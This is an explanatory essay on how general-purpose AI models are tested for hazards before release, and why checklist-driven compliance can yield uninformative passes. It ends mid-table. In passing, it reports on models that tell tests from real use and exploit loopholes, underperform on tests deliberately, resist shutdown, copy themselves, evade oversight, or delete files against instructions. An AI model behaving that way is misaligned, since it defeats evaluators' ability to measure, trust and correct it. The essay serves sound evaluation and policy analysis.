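# Testing general-purpose AI models for many hazards before release, and why tick-box assessments fall short

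## How a general-purpose model is tested before release

A general-purpose AI model, often called a "foundation model", can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. Before releasing a new model, the developer tests whether it could cause harm or help somebody else cause it. For example, the model might guide a novice towards a weapon, break into a computer network, manipulate the people who talk to it, act against its instructions, or do everyday damage such as giving bad medical advice. Outside organisations also run some of these tests. The results inform the decision about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

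Even the people who do this testing disagree about how much it can establish. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, AI companies and outside evaluators say the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, still considers test results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

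### Hazard, risk, capability, propensity and safeguard

An assessment depends on distinguishing hazard, capability, propensity, safeguards and risk, which everyday speech blurs. For example, an animal shelter may have to decide whether to rehome a large dog. The hazard, or source of possible harm, is that the dog may bite someone. Its capability is what it could do at full strength. A mastiff, unlike a chihuahua, can break a child's arm. Its propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it snaps when somebody takes its food away. A muzzle and a fenced garden are safeguards, which make harm less likely without weakening the dog's jaw. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, and it depends on the home. The same dog in the same muzzle poses a larger risk in a flat with toddlers than on a farm with two adults.

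For an AI model, the hazard might be help with a cyberattack. Capability means what the model can do when testers prompt and equip it properly. Testers call drawing out this full capability "elicitation". A poor result from a careless prompt is only weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Propensity includes, for example, whether the model deletes files that its user told it to leave alone. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who has access.

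The relative importance of a model's capability and propensity depends on how the harm would come about. A criminal can misuse a model that has no tendency to misbehave, so someone testing for misuse mostly wants to know how capable the model is and how well its safeguards hold. If the worry is that the model will act against its instructions unprompted, its propensity to do so matters as well.

Test results can also depend on whether the tester has the finished product or only the model inside it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), the public usually uses a "filtered" model, with extra components that enable or block certain kinds of interaction. Tests with and without these components can give different results, and both can be correct.

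### Why breadth makes testing hard

American car safety testing is fairly settled. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets standards. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) contrasts this with AI. People use a car for one main purpose, and engineers know roughly how cars crash. Some AI systems are like cars in this respect. If a system only recognises one kind of image, the tester can collect images of that kind and count the errors.

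Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. One model may answer a patient's question about a drug, sort job applications for one firm and write software for another, and somebody may later connect it to a tool that did not exist when the tests ran. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that interviewed 16 experts for its study, says this makes it harder for developers to predict who will use the model, in what setting, and therefore when it can cause harm. It adds that because hundreds of applications may depend on a single model, one fault can appear in all of them.

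Language model testing also lacks the strong theory that lets testers in aerospace and medicine draw conclusions about cases they have not tried. An engineer who has loaded a wing until it breaks, for example, can calculate a good deal about how it behaves under smaller loads. A tester who has put 600 questions to a language model has no comparable theory for predicting its answer to the 601st, and the institute found that small changes to an application built on the model can alter its behaviour unpredictably.

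A model with a wider range of uses can also cause harm in more ways. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested its Gemini models. Models that accept pictures need tests that text-only models do not. One such test shows the model a photograph of a person and asks about their level of education, which a photograph can't reveal, to see whether the answer relies on a stereotype. Testers also can't simply translate an English test into other languages, because many harms take different forms in different cultures. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that the results gain more sources of variance as testing widens from a model to a system, and then to several agents acting together.

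### The main types of test

Testers therefore sample, and they have several ways of doing it.

The cheapest test is usually a question set, or benchmark, which asks every model the same questions and scores the answers so that models can be compared. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the knowledge they ask for could serve a good purpose or a bad one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were right about half the time. The best model was right about 67% of the time. Even when models flagged a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it. The results are therefore evidence about both the models' capability and one safeguard, their training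 to refuse.

In an agent task, the model gets a goal and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and works through many steps on its own. The grader checks whether the model achieved the goal.

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its failures. Human testers of Gemini adapted their approach to the model's replies during a conversation, which they could not have done with a fixed list of questions.

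An uplift study compares how well two groups do the same task, one with a model's help and one without. It is a more direct test of misuse risk than a set of written questions, because a model's score on the questions doesn't show how much a novice could do with its answers.

In a simulation, testers put the model in a staged situation, such as a mock company with e-mail, and record what it does when it has the chance to break a rule. They use simulations mostly to study propensity.

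A single hazard often requires more than one type of test. For bias, evaluators can use both benchmarks and red-teaming. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini included BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for bias, and live conversations with human testers.

### One assessment, step by step

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a new model and worries, among other things, that it might help somebody make a toxic chemical.

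**Choosing hazards.** Developers first have to identify the hazards a model might pose. Weidinger and colleagues suggest doing this through foresight, by teams who understand both the technology and the society it will enter, and by monitoring incidents involving models already in use. The developer then decides what to measure first. Google DeepMind included both established harms, such as threats to child safety and breaches of privacy, and emerging ones, such as AI-assisted production of bioweapons, reasoning that much the same methods work for both.

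Some tests run during training. Google DeepMind calls these development evaluations, and engineers use them to track how successive versions of the model are doing. Assurance evaluations come before the release decision and use prompts that the development team has never had access to. This separation matters because, if engineers tune a model against known questions or the questions get into the training data, the score rises and may no longer reflect how the model behaves elsewhere.

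Testers often want safeguards turned off when they measure a model's capabilities, because a model that refuses to discuss toxic chemicals shows them little of what it could explain. Developers therefore frequently give government testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

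To test the safeguards, the testers then switch the refusals and filters back on, and red-teamers try to get the same chemical help out of the protected model. If they succeed, the developer fixes the fault and the testers try again. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the whole process to NPR as a cycle of testing and fixing that continues until the developer decides whether to release the model.

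**Comparing the results with thresholds.** A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back the model. Test results seldom show clearly whether a model has reached one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though it had not shown that they would.

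After testing, the developer can release the model fully, release it with extra safeguards or to a limited group, or postpone the release. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too strong at hacking to release publicly and gave access only to approved organisations (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models before launch*).

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model. It includes the model's test results but can give little detail about how the developer reached them.

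**Monitoring.** After release, the developer watches how people use and abuse the model, and uses what it learns to help choose which hazards to test for in the next one. Weidinger and colleagues connect this step with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects become clear only once it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change. They conclude that a developer should test at many points, from early training to long after launch. In practice, the steps listed here therefore overlap.

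### Who does the testing

Testing before release in its present form is only a few years old. In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and for a model's propensity to use them harmfully, and should base decisions about training and release on the results. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. By that summer France, Canada, Japan and Singapore also had institutes. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They also warn that reliable testing before release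 has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

Developers do most of the testing, and many have hired dedicated evaluation teams. Google DeepMind also has two internal councils that review safety work and can ask for more. One of the councils focuses on extreme risks.

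The British government's AI Security Institute, which took that name in 2025, tests advanced models, sometimes before release. It also provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*.

Its American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name was in use by 12 October 2026, two weeks after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one, however advanced they are.

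The centre has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, under all three of its names. It mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public had not seen.

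The centre's position in late 2026 is uncertain. AP reported in November that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by the news site The Information. The centre still has a role in the government's framework for testing models before deployment, but it has far fewer staff and far less computing power than the companies whose models it tests, as Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold.

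The remaining evaluators include non-profits and commercial firms, whose independence from the developers varies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent non-profit, and SecureBio, another non-profit, tests what models can do in biology. Scale AI, a company, builds question sets, and the consulting firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. Academics and civil society groups also run evaluations. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for legislation on independent checks, estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide specialise in this work.

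## How an assessment becomes a tick-box exercise

Governments have begun to write rules for testing models before release. Most of these rules start from a general duty to find out whether a model is dangerous and act on the answer, then break that duty into documents and tests that an official can ask to see. A developer can supply all of these and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

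### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act covers the most models and the most kinds of harm. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this category. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, lists the four duties Article 55 places on developers of these models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. The article's wording is broad and gives almost no detail about how to comply.

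The detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers severe risks, commits signatories to writing a "state-of-the-art" safety framework that explains how they will manage those risks, and to carrying out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Developers can choose not to sign the Code, but they must then comply with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

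The United States has no comparable federal law. In Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A developer may ask whether its model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass the test, but also harder to find mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch an error.

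On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed another accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is also voluntary, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and nobody can enforce it in court.

Binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers have two main duties, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025). They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they must publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card counts as such a report. Breaking the framework can bring a fine of up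 to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 use the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois adds one substantial duty, which is that developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). CSIS found that legislators in California and New York also considered compulsory outside evaluation but dropped it before their bills became law. Developers in those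 two states only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

These state laws could still change. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trahan, a Democrat, may go ahead without her Republican co-author. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes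 a continuing dispute in early December over whether Congress should override state law at all.

### From a broad duty to a list

An official can't tell from looking at a model whether its developer has managed the risks, so someone has to translate that duty into things an official can check. In the EU, the Code does much of this. A framework under the Code must describe, among other things, the points in development that trigger extra tests, the levels of risk the developer has defined, the protections needed at each level, and who in the company is responsible. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

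The translation is unavoidable, and each item on the list is sensible, but problems start when people inside the company work to the list. Managers assign staff and deadlines to each item and count it as finished when the corresponding document exists. The developer in the previous section, which worried that its model might help somebody make a toxic chemical, may have a line in its plan that reads "chemical weapons: evaluate". A set of multiple-choice questions would complete that item in an afternoon, while an uplift study would take months of recruitment and supervision. If the launch is three weeks away, the developer will run the question set. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the public summary may look much the same whichever test was run.

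This is a case of what economists call Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The result is a tick-box assessment, in which the developer completes every required step but a dangerous model would probably also have passed.

The wording of a rule affects how easily an assessment can become a tick-box exercise. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, outside evaluators and security, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds and tests. The statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that runs an easy test and truthfully reports that it was easy has probably complied. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the developer must follow its own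 framework, it can comply more easily if the framework is vague.

The Code leaves less room for tick-box assessment. Developers must state and justify the level of risk they accept, and signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate severe risk. A regulator could use that language to reject a complete but uninformative file if its staff can tell a good test from a bad one. When the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter presented the final text, they asked the European Commission to expand the safety unit of its AI Office to 100 people and warned that staff there were constantly working to urgent deadlines. An official in a hurry can easily confirm that a document arrived on time, but it takes much longer to work out whether the test it describes would have caught a dangerous model.

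The lists also tend to be modest for a political reason. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that the more demanding American bills had failed, while those that matched what companies were already doing became law. Such a law can hold a company to its existing practices and require competitors to adopt them, but it gives the companies that wrote the original documents less reason to improve their tests.

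### When a pass is evidence

A smoke alarm without a battery stays silent whether or not the house is on fire, so its silence is no evidence about fire. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo built an account of evidence on this point in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). In her terms, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. A test of the claim "this model can't do serious harm of this kind" is therefore severe only if a model that could do such harm would probably fail it.

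Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that safe models pass the test 95% of the time. If *d* is the share of dangerous models that pass, the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed is:

(0.10 × *d*) ÷ (0.10 × *d* + 0.90 × 0.95)

Among 1,000 hypothetical models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and 855 of the safe ones pass the test. If dangerous models pass 90% of the time, 90 of the 945 models that pass are dangerous, or about 9.5%. The developer learns almost nothing from a pass, because the chance of danger was 10% before the test. If dangerous models pass only 10% of the time, 10 of the 865 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1.2%.

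| Share of dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 66.7% |

The last column shows that failing the weak test isn't very informative either. A developer whose model failed it could fairly reply that the model was probably still safe.

A test that nearly every model fails can be as uninformative as one that nearly every model passes. If safe and dangerous models both pass 10% of the time, a model that had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test still has a 10% chance after passing it. The test has to separate safe models from dangerous ones, and a difficult test doesn't necessarily do that.

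Adding more weak tests is a poor remedy. If a developer runs ten independent tests, each of which dangerous models pass 90% of the time, a model that passes all ten still has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. It would take 42 such passes to lower that chance as far as a single pass on the severe test does. Real tests are rarely independent, because a flaw that lets a dangerous model pass one of them, such as a careless prompt or a missing tool, may well let it pass the others. A long list of passes can therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

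Nobody knows the true value of *d*, because there is no collection of models already known to be dangerous on which to measure it. The 10% starting figure is also only an illustration. A tester can still get some idea of *d*, for example by running the test on a model known from other evidence to have the capability. If the test misses the capability, a pass by the new model means little; if the test flags it, the result is encouraging, though the new model may differ from the one used for the check. Even a rough estimate is useful, because the difference between 90% and 10% is so large.

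### Grades for the developers' frameworks

No public dataset shows how severe developers' tests are, but researchers have systematically graded what developers have promised to do. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework never mentioned the subject, to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

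Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the researchers themselves call it aspirational. But when they combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, it scored 54%. A company could therefore score three times the median using only provisions that companies had already adopted.

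The imaginary framework scored highest on governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), at 75%, and lowest on risk analysis, at 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. If so, the parts of a framework that would make a test result meaningful are the hardest to write. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity. Unless a company states how much risk it would accept, outsiders will find it hard to tell what result would have counted as a failure.

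This study graded documents, so it can't show directly that the companies' assessments are tick-box exercises. A company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment to share its evaluation results. Its draft framework also contained specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published a month after the model's release, left those thresholds out.

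A high score would not have shown that a company's process was good, because the researchers checked whether a process was present and could not judge its quality. They point out that a company could score well for having thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model. Their grading is also a checklist, so a company could improve its score by adding paragraphs. Two smaller reasons for caution are that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and that the grading covers a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

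The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, collected public documents, benchmark results and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, which together cover 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

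The experts found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but judged that these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. One would expect such gaps if companies were writing to a list, although a company might also publish an unfinished framework because the science is unfinished. The Future of Life Institute gave all three leading companies higher grades for sharing information (B+ or B-) than for assessing risk (C+), perhaps because publishing a document is easier than running an informative test. This gap is weak evidence, though, because the experts chose their own weights and may have applied a harsher standard to one area than to the other.

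They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line, and that some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place. Even a severe test is of limited use if the developer can change what happens when a model fails it.

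### Safetywashing

A developer can also complete a list by choosing tests that its model would do well on anyway. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Safetywashing*. They gave a range of language models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They then checked how closely scores on well-known safety benchmarks correlated with the capability scores.

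Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, the correlation with capability was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. A company that trained a larger model would probably see its TruthfulQA score rise without having done any work on safety, and could then present the rise as progress on safety. Researchers have called this "safetywashing". But more capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, and some measures of bias were only weakly correlated with capability.

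A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models give fewer wrong answers about medicine, patients benefit, whatever the reason for the improvement. The problem comes when a developer offers the score as evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because the models that could do the most harm are often the most capable ones, which tend to score higher on such a benchmark. Suppose that dangerous models pass 99% of the time and safe ones 95%. In the earlier example, a pass would then *raise* the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 10.4%.

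The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, so its exact correlations are out of date, but the method still works and its lesson soon led to a better test. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues designed a test to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They asked a model a neutral question to find out what it would normally answer, then pressured it to say something else. A model that was merely mistaken did not count as lying. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, a difference that a test like TruthfulQA would have tended to hide.

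### What checklists are good for

Lists are still useful because they set a minimum, which matters most for companies that would otherwise do nothing. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they noted that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A large developer that released a new frontier model there today without any report would be breaking the law, whereas in 2025 it would only have been breaking a voluntary commitment.

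Lists also reveal omissions and make companies comparable. Stelling and colleagues could build their imaginary framework only because they had asked the same 65 questions of every company, and each provision in it is evidence against a claim that the provision is impractical. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends the states' approach on different grounds. He argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because detailed technical rules would go out of date faster than legislators could revise them. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is less persuasive as a defence of letting developers report a test without evidence of what it can detect, because a requirement to provide that evidence would not go out of date when the tests changed.

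Illinois' audits may help here. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from trusting developers' own documents to verifying them. How much they help will depend on their scope, because an auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its promises will approve a weak test if the developer promised and ran one.

Medicine has tried a checklist on a large scale, with mixed results. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. The items include steps such as confirming who the patient is and where to cut, and counting the sponges before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced at eight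 hospitals around the world and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. However, the study had no control group and compared each hospital only with its own past, so other changes, or the presence of researchers, could account for some of the improvement.

The Canadian province of Ontario then made hospitals report publicly on whether they used such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before they adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. Hospitals reported that they used the checklist almost every time. Yet the death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly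 changed. The checklist may still have helped, since the margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), a commentary published alongside the Ontario study, that the most likely reason was that many teams weren't really using the checklist, despite what their hospitals reported. He also thought three months was too short for a team to change how it works. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had introduced the checklist with training and local leaders, while Ontario's hospitals were mainly required to report its use. But Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and the earlier study may have overstated the benefit. The two studies don't show which explanation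 is right, but on any of them, a compliance rate close to 100% was a poor guide to how much safer patients had become.

Ontario could find this out because hospitals record deaths. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no comparable count, particularly for catastrophes that have never happened. It has to judge its tests by what they could have detected, and a checklist can require it to do so. The list could follow "chemical weapons: evaluate" with a line for how the same test performed on a model already known to have the capability. A developer could still fill in that line carelessly, but a missing or poor answer would show readers that the pass was weak evidence.

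## Choosing which hazards to test

A test for chemical weapons doesn't show whether a model encourages eating disorders, so a developer has to decide which hazards to look for before designing any tests. A developer that leaves one out may learn of the problem only after the model has hurt somebody. The American executive order on model testing covers only cyberattacks. The European Union's Code of Practice covers much more and includes a procedure for deciding which hazards to include.

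### How the EU Code builds a list

Developers that sign the European Commission's Code start from five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Under these headings, they list specific risks their model might pose. They have to draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material, harm to the environment and concentration of power. They must also consider outside evidence, such as incidents and near misses involving similar models.

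They then examine the nature of each risk. To be included, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities" (roughly, those of the most advanced models), have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. The case for including it is stronger if, for example, the harm would unfold faster than anyone could respond, would be hard to reverse, or could be caused by only a few people.

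The developer also works out where each risk would come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities as possible sources, such as long-term planning and evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias. Another 13 sources concern the model's setting, including what tools it can access, how many people use it and how closely anyone supervises it.

Suppose a developer wonders whether its chatbot could deepen the isolation of depressed teenagers. This is a public health risk, and its sources might include the model's persuasiveness and its very large number of users. But the procedure also requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, which is hard to judge here. An older, weaker chatbot can keep a lonely teenager talking all night too, so one employee could argue that the risk doesn't qualify and drop it. Another could keep it on the grounds that newer models are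 more persuasive. Both would be following the procedure, but they would produce different lists of risks to test.

Whatever this analysis concludes, the Code requires developers to assess four hazards:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for example because a model makes such weapons much easier to obtain;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
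- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

For every risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios for how the harm could happen. For a toxic chemical, one scenario might involve a lone novice with some laboratory training, and another a well-funded group of chemists. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people in the scenario would be, so a developer that considers only the novice can justify a much weaker test.

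A developer could formally complete this step by copying out the four compulsory hazards and writing a sentence under each. A more informative file would also list the hazards the developer considered and rejected, with reasons, so readers could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

### Two lists at one company

OpenAI has published two hazard lists, one for its own use and one for regulators. The first, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "tracks" three hazards: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. OpenAI measures these capabilities for each release the framework covers.

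To join the tracked list, a hazard must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools available in about 2021.
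- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

These criteria exclude many everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring, which long predates AI and doesn't kill thousands of people. Requiring that a capability be measurable can also keep a hazard off the tracked list just because no good test for it exists. OpenAI partly deals with this through a second group of "research categories", for which it is still developing tests or working out how the harm would happen. These categories include models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that deliberately underperform on tests, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

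A developer may track a hazard without testing for it separately. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the results as indicators for both biological and chemical weapons. If the developer in the earlier example did the same, it would judge its model's ability to help make a toxic chemical largely from biological tests.

Developers can also drop hazards from the list they test. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasiveness, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) found that experts were split over OpenAI's new framework, with some praising its clearer categories and stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as self-replication. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness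 Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

OpenAI's second list includes manipulation again. It appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May and said the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new list sets a lower bar for severity, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. It contains only the Code's four compulsory hazards, and its definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risk repeat the Code almost word for word. That is understandable in a compliance document, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI searched more widely and rejected other hazards or started with the compulsory ones.

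Adding manipulation to the list has not yet led to much testing before release. OpenAI calls its approach to this hazard "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and on how posts spread, and testing the model alone shows neither. But the Code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk for all four compulsory hazards, and OpenAI's published framework defines them for only three. The published version is a summary, so the full framework may contain more.

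OpenAI may soon change its own list of hazards. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it classified a model called Astra as its first to reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks (*Path to Astra*).

### What the lists leave out

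Some public benchmarks instead try to cover everything. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk into 94 dimensions, ranging from insults to the loss of human control. The researchers, most of them at institutes in Beijing, describe AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, as another broad test that uses large numbers of hostile prompts to check for problems such as misinformation and bias. The table compares the 94-dimension benchmark with the Code and OpenAI's two lists.

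| Hazard | EU Code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | ForesightSafety Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Listed | Includes biology, chemistry and weapons |
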